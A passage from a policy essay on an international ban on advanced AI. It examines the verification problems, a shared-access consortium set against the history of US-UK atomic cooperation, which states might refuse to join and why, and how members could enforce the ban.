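It would also be hard to check that a rival's AI was narrow. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system can do. Inspectors could check how much computing power went into training it, but Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms steadily reduce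 the amount needed for a given level of ability. A limit on computing power that kept AI narrow this year might not do so in three years, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

### Shared access

A country can use advanced AI without building it, by buying access from a foreign company or sharing control of a system that several governments own. Either kind of system could in principle do all of AI's jobs, because it would be advanced AI. Shared access would let most countries give up building these systems, but the systems would still exist, and so would much of the danger.

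Hendrycks and colleagues briefly discuss an international consortium, a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that many countries run together. They compare it to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union would not accept. They say policymakers have shown less interest in a consortium than in a single national project. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller mentions agreements to share technology as a way to reassure a rival, which might then have less reason to attack.

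The main objection to shared access is that whoever runs the system can cut others off, and is most likely to do so in a crisis, when the others need it most. Britain, for example, pooled its atomic bomb research with the United States during the Second World War, and in 1944 Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that full cooperation would continue after the war. Congress ended most of it by law in 1946. In January 1947, British ministers decided to build their own bomb. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs.

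Britain could recover because some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. A country that had used foreign AI for ten years might have neither the specialists nor the chips to start again. If many countries kept their own AI programmes as insurance, shared access would not replace much national development.

One remedy is to give every member a complete copy of the system in a data centre on its own territory. A member that was cut off would lose only later improvements. But a government with its own copy could remove the safeguards and use it in secret, and thieves would have more places to steal it from. The members could instead build the system so that it ran only with several governments' consent, but then any group large enough to block that consent could switch it off in a crisis. It seems impossible to guarantee both joint control and permanent access.

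Secrecy limits shared access too. A government would not want to run its intelligence files or war plans through a computer that a rival could monitor. Allies might accept sharing one, as Britain relied on American gas, but the United States and China probably would not. Shared access therefore suits medical research and ordinary business better than code-breaking or military command.

### Who would refuse to join a ban?

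If nuclear deterrence is what makes it safe to give up AI, countries without nuclear weapons have the best reason to refuse. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and about thirty more have an American nuclear guarantee. Ukraine has neither, and it is using AI to make its drones more autonomous in a war against a nuclear power. It could hardly agree to give up AI altogether, though it might accept a ban that still allowed narrow software for guiding drones.

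The redundancy argument implies a similar prediction about gas, which was not very accurate. Most non-nuclear states supported a chemical ban while the superpowers delayed. The same could happen with AI, since a country with no hope of leading the race loses little if the leaders stop. Russia would have an especially good reason to support a ban, because it has a large nuclear arsenal and weak AI.

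The country leading in AI may be the hardest to persuade. Pimpale argues that it has no incentive to join a treaty, because only the countries behind it would benefit. But if the leader also feared losing control of its own systems, it would gain something from stopping too, though it would have to fear this more than it valued its lead. By the time the superpowers gave up gas, neither was giving up an advantage it expected to keep.

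Countries that rely on cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, already have the secure access that a consortium would struggle to guarantee, because nobody can take away a model they already have. A ban on training more powerful systems would deny them only future releases, and many might accept it. They would have much more reason to resist a ban on running the models they already use, and inspectors would have trouble finding all the copies. China might also object to limits on open models. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see these models as a long-term way to gain influence abroad, even though they are less powerful.

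The number of countries also affects whether breaking a ban is worthwhile. Dasdan describes a result from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on group decisions. Suppose a country that breaks a ban gains 10 units and causes 100 units of harm, spread evenly over all countries. With two countries, it bears 50 units itself and does better to comply, but with twenty it bears only 5 and does better to cheat. The result holds for harms divided among countries, such as a general rise in hacking, but not for a disaster that would destroy every country, because each would bear its own full loss however many others there were.

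Members could also penalize countries that refuse. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce rules for keeping military AI distinct from civilian AI. Companies would join partly to avoid losing access to valuable markets. The same pressure might bring in countries that wanted chips or cloud computing, but it would be weaker against a country that already had enough of both. Hendrycks and colleagues would try to keep AI chips away from small pariah states altogether. North Korea is used to sanctions and already has nuclear weapons, so it would have little to lose by refusing.

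The ratings in the table are rough, and those for shared access assume that the country does not control the system alone.

| Job | Nuclear deterrence | Threats of sabotage | Narrower AI | Shared access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-breaking and cyber operations | No | No | Partly | Among close allies |
| Intelligence analysis | No | No | Largely for pictures, less for judgement | Among close allies |
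| Weapons design | No | Only by slowing a rival's | Partly; good for guidance | Among close allies |
| Command | No | No | Partly | Poorly; access could end in a crisis |
| Scientific research | No | No | Partly | Yes, while access lasts |
| Economic growth | No | No | Partly | Yes, while access lasts |
| Protection from a rival with better AI | Probably against invasion, but not against spying or sabotage | Uncertain | A little, through cheap drones | Only if the rival shares its AI too |
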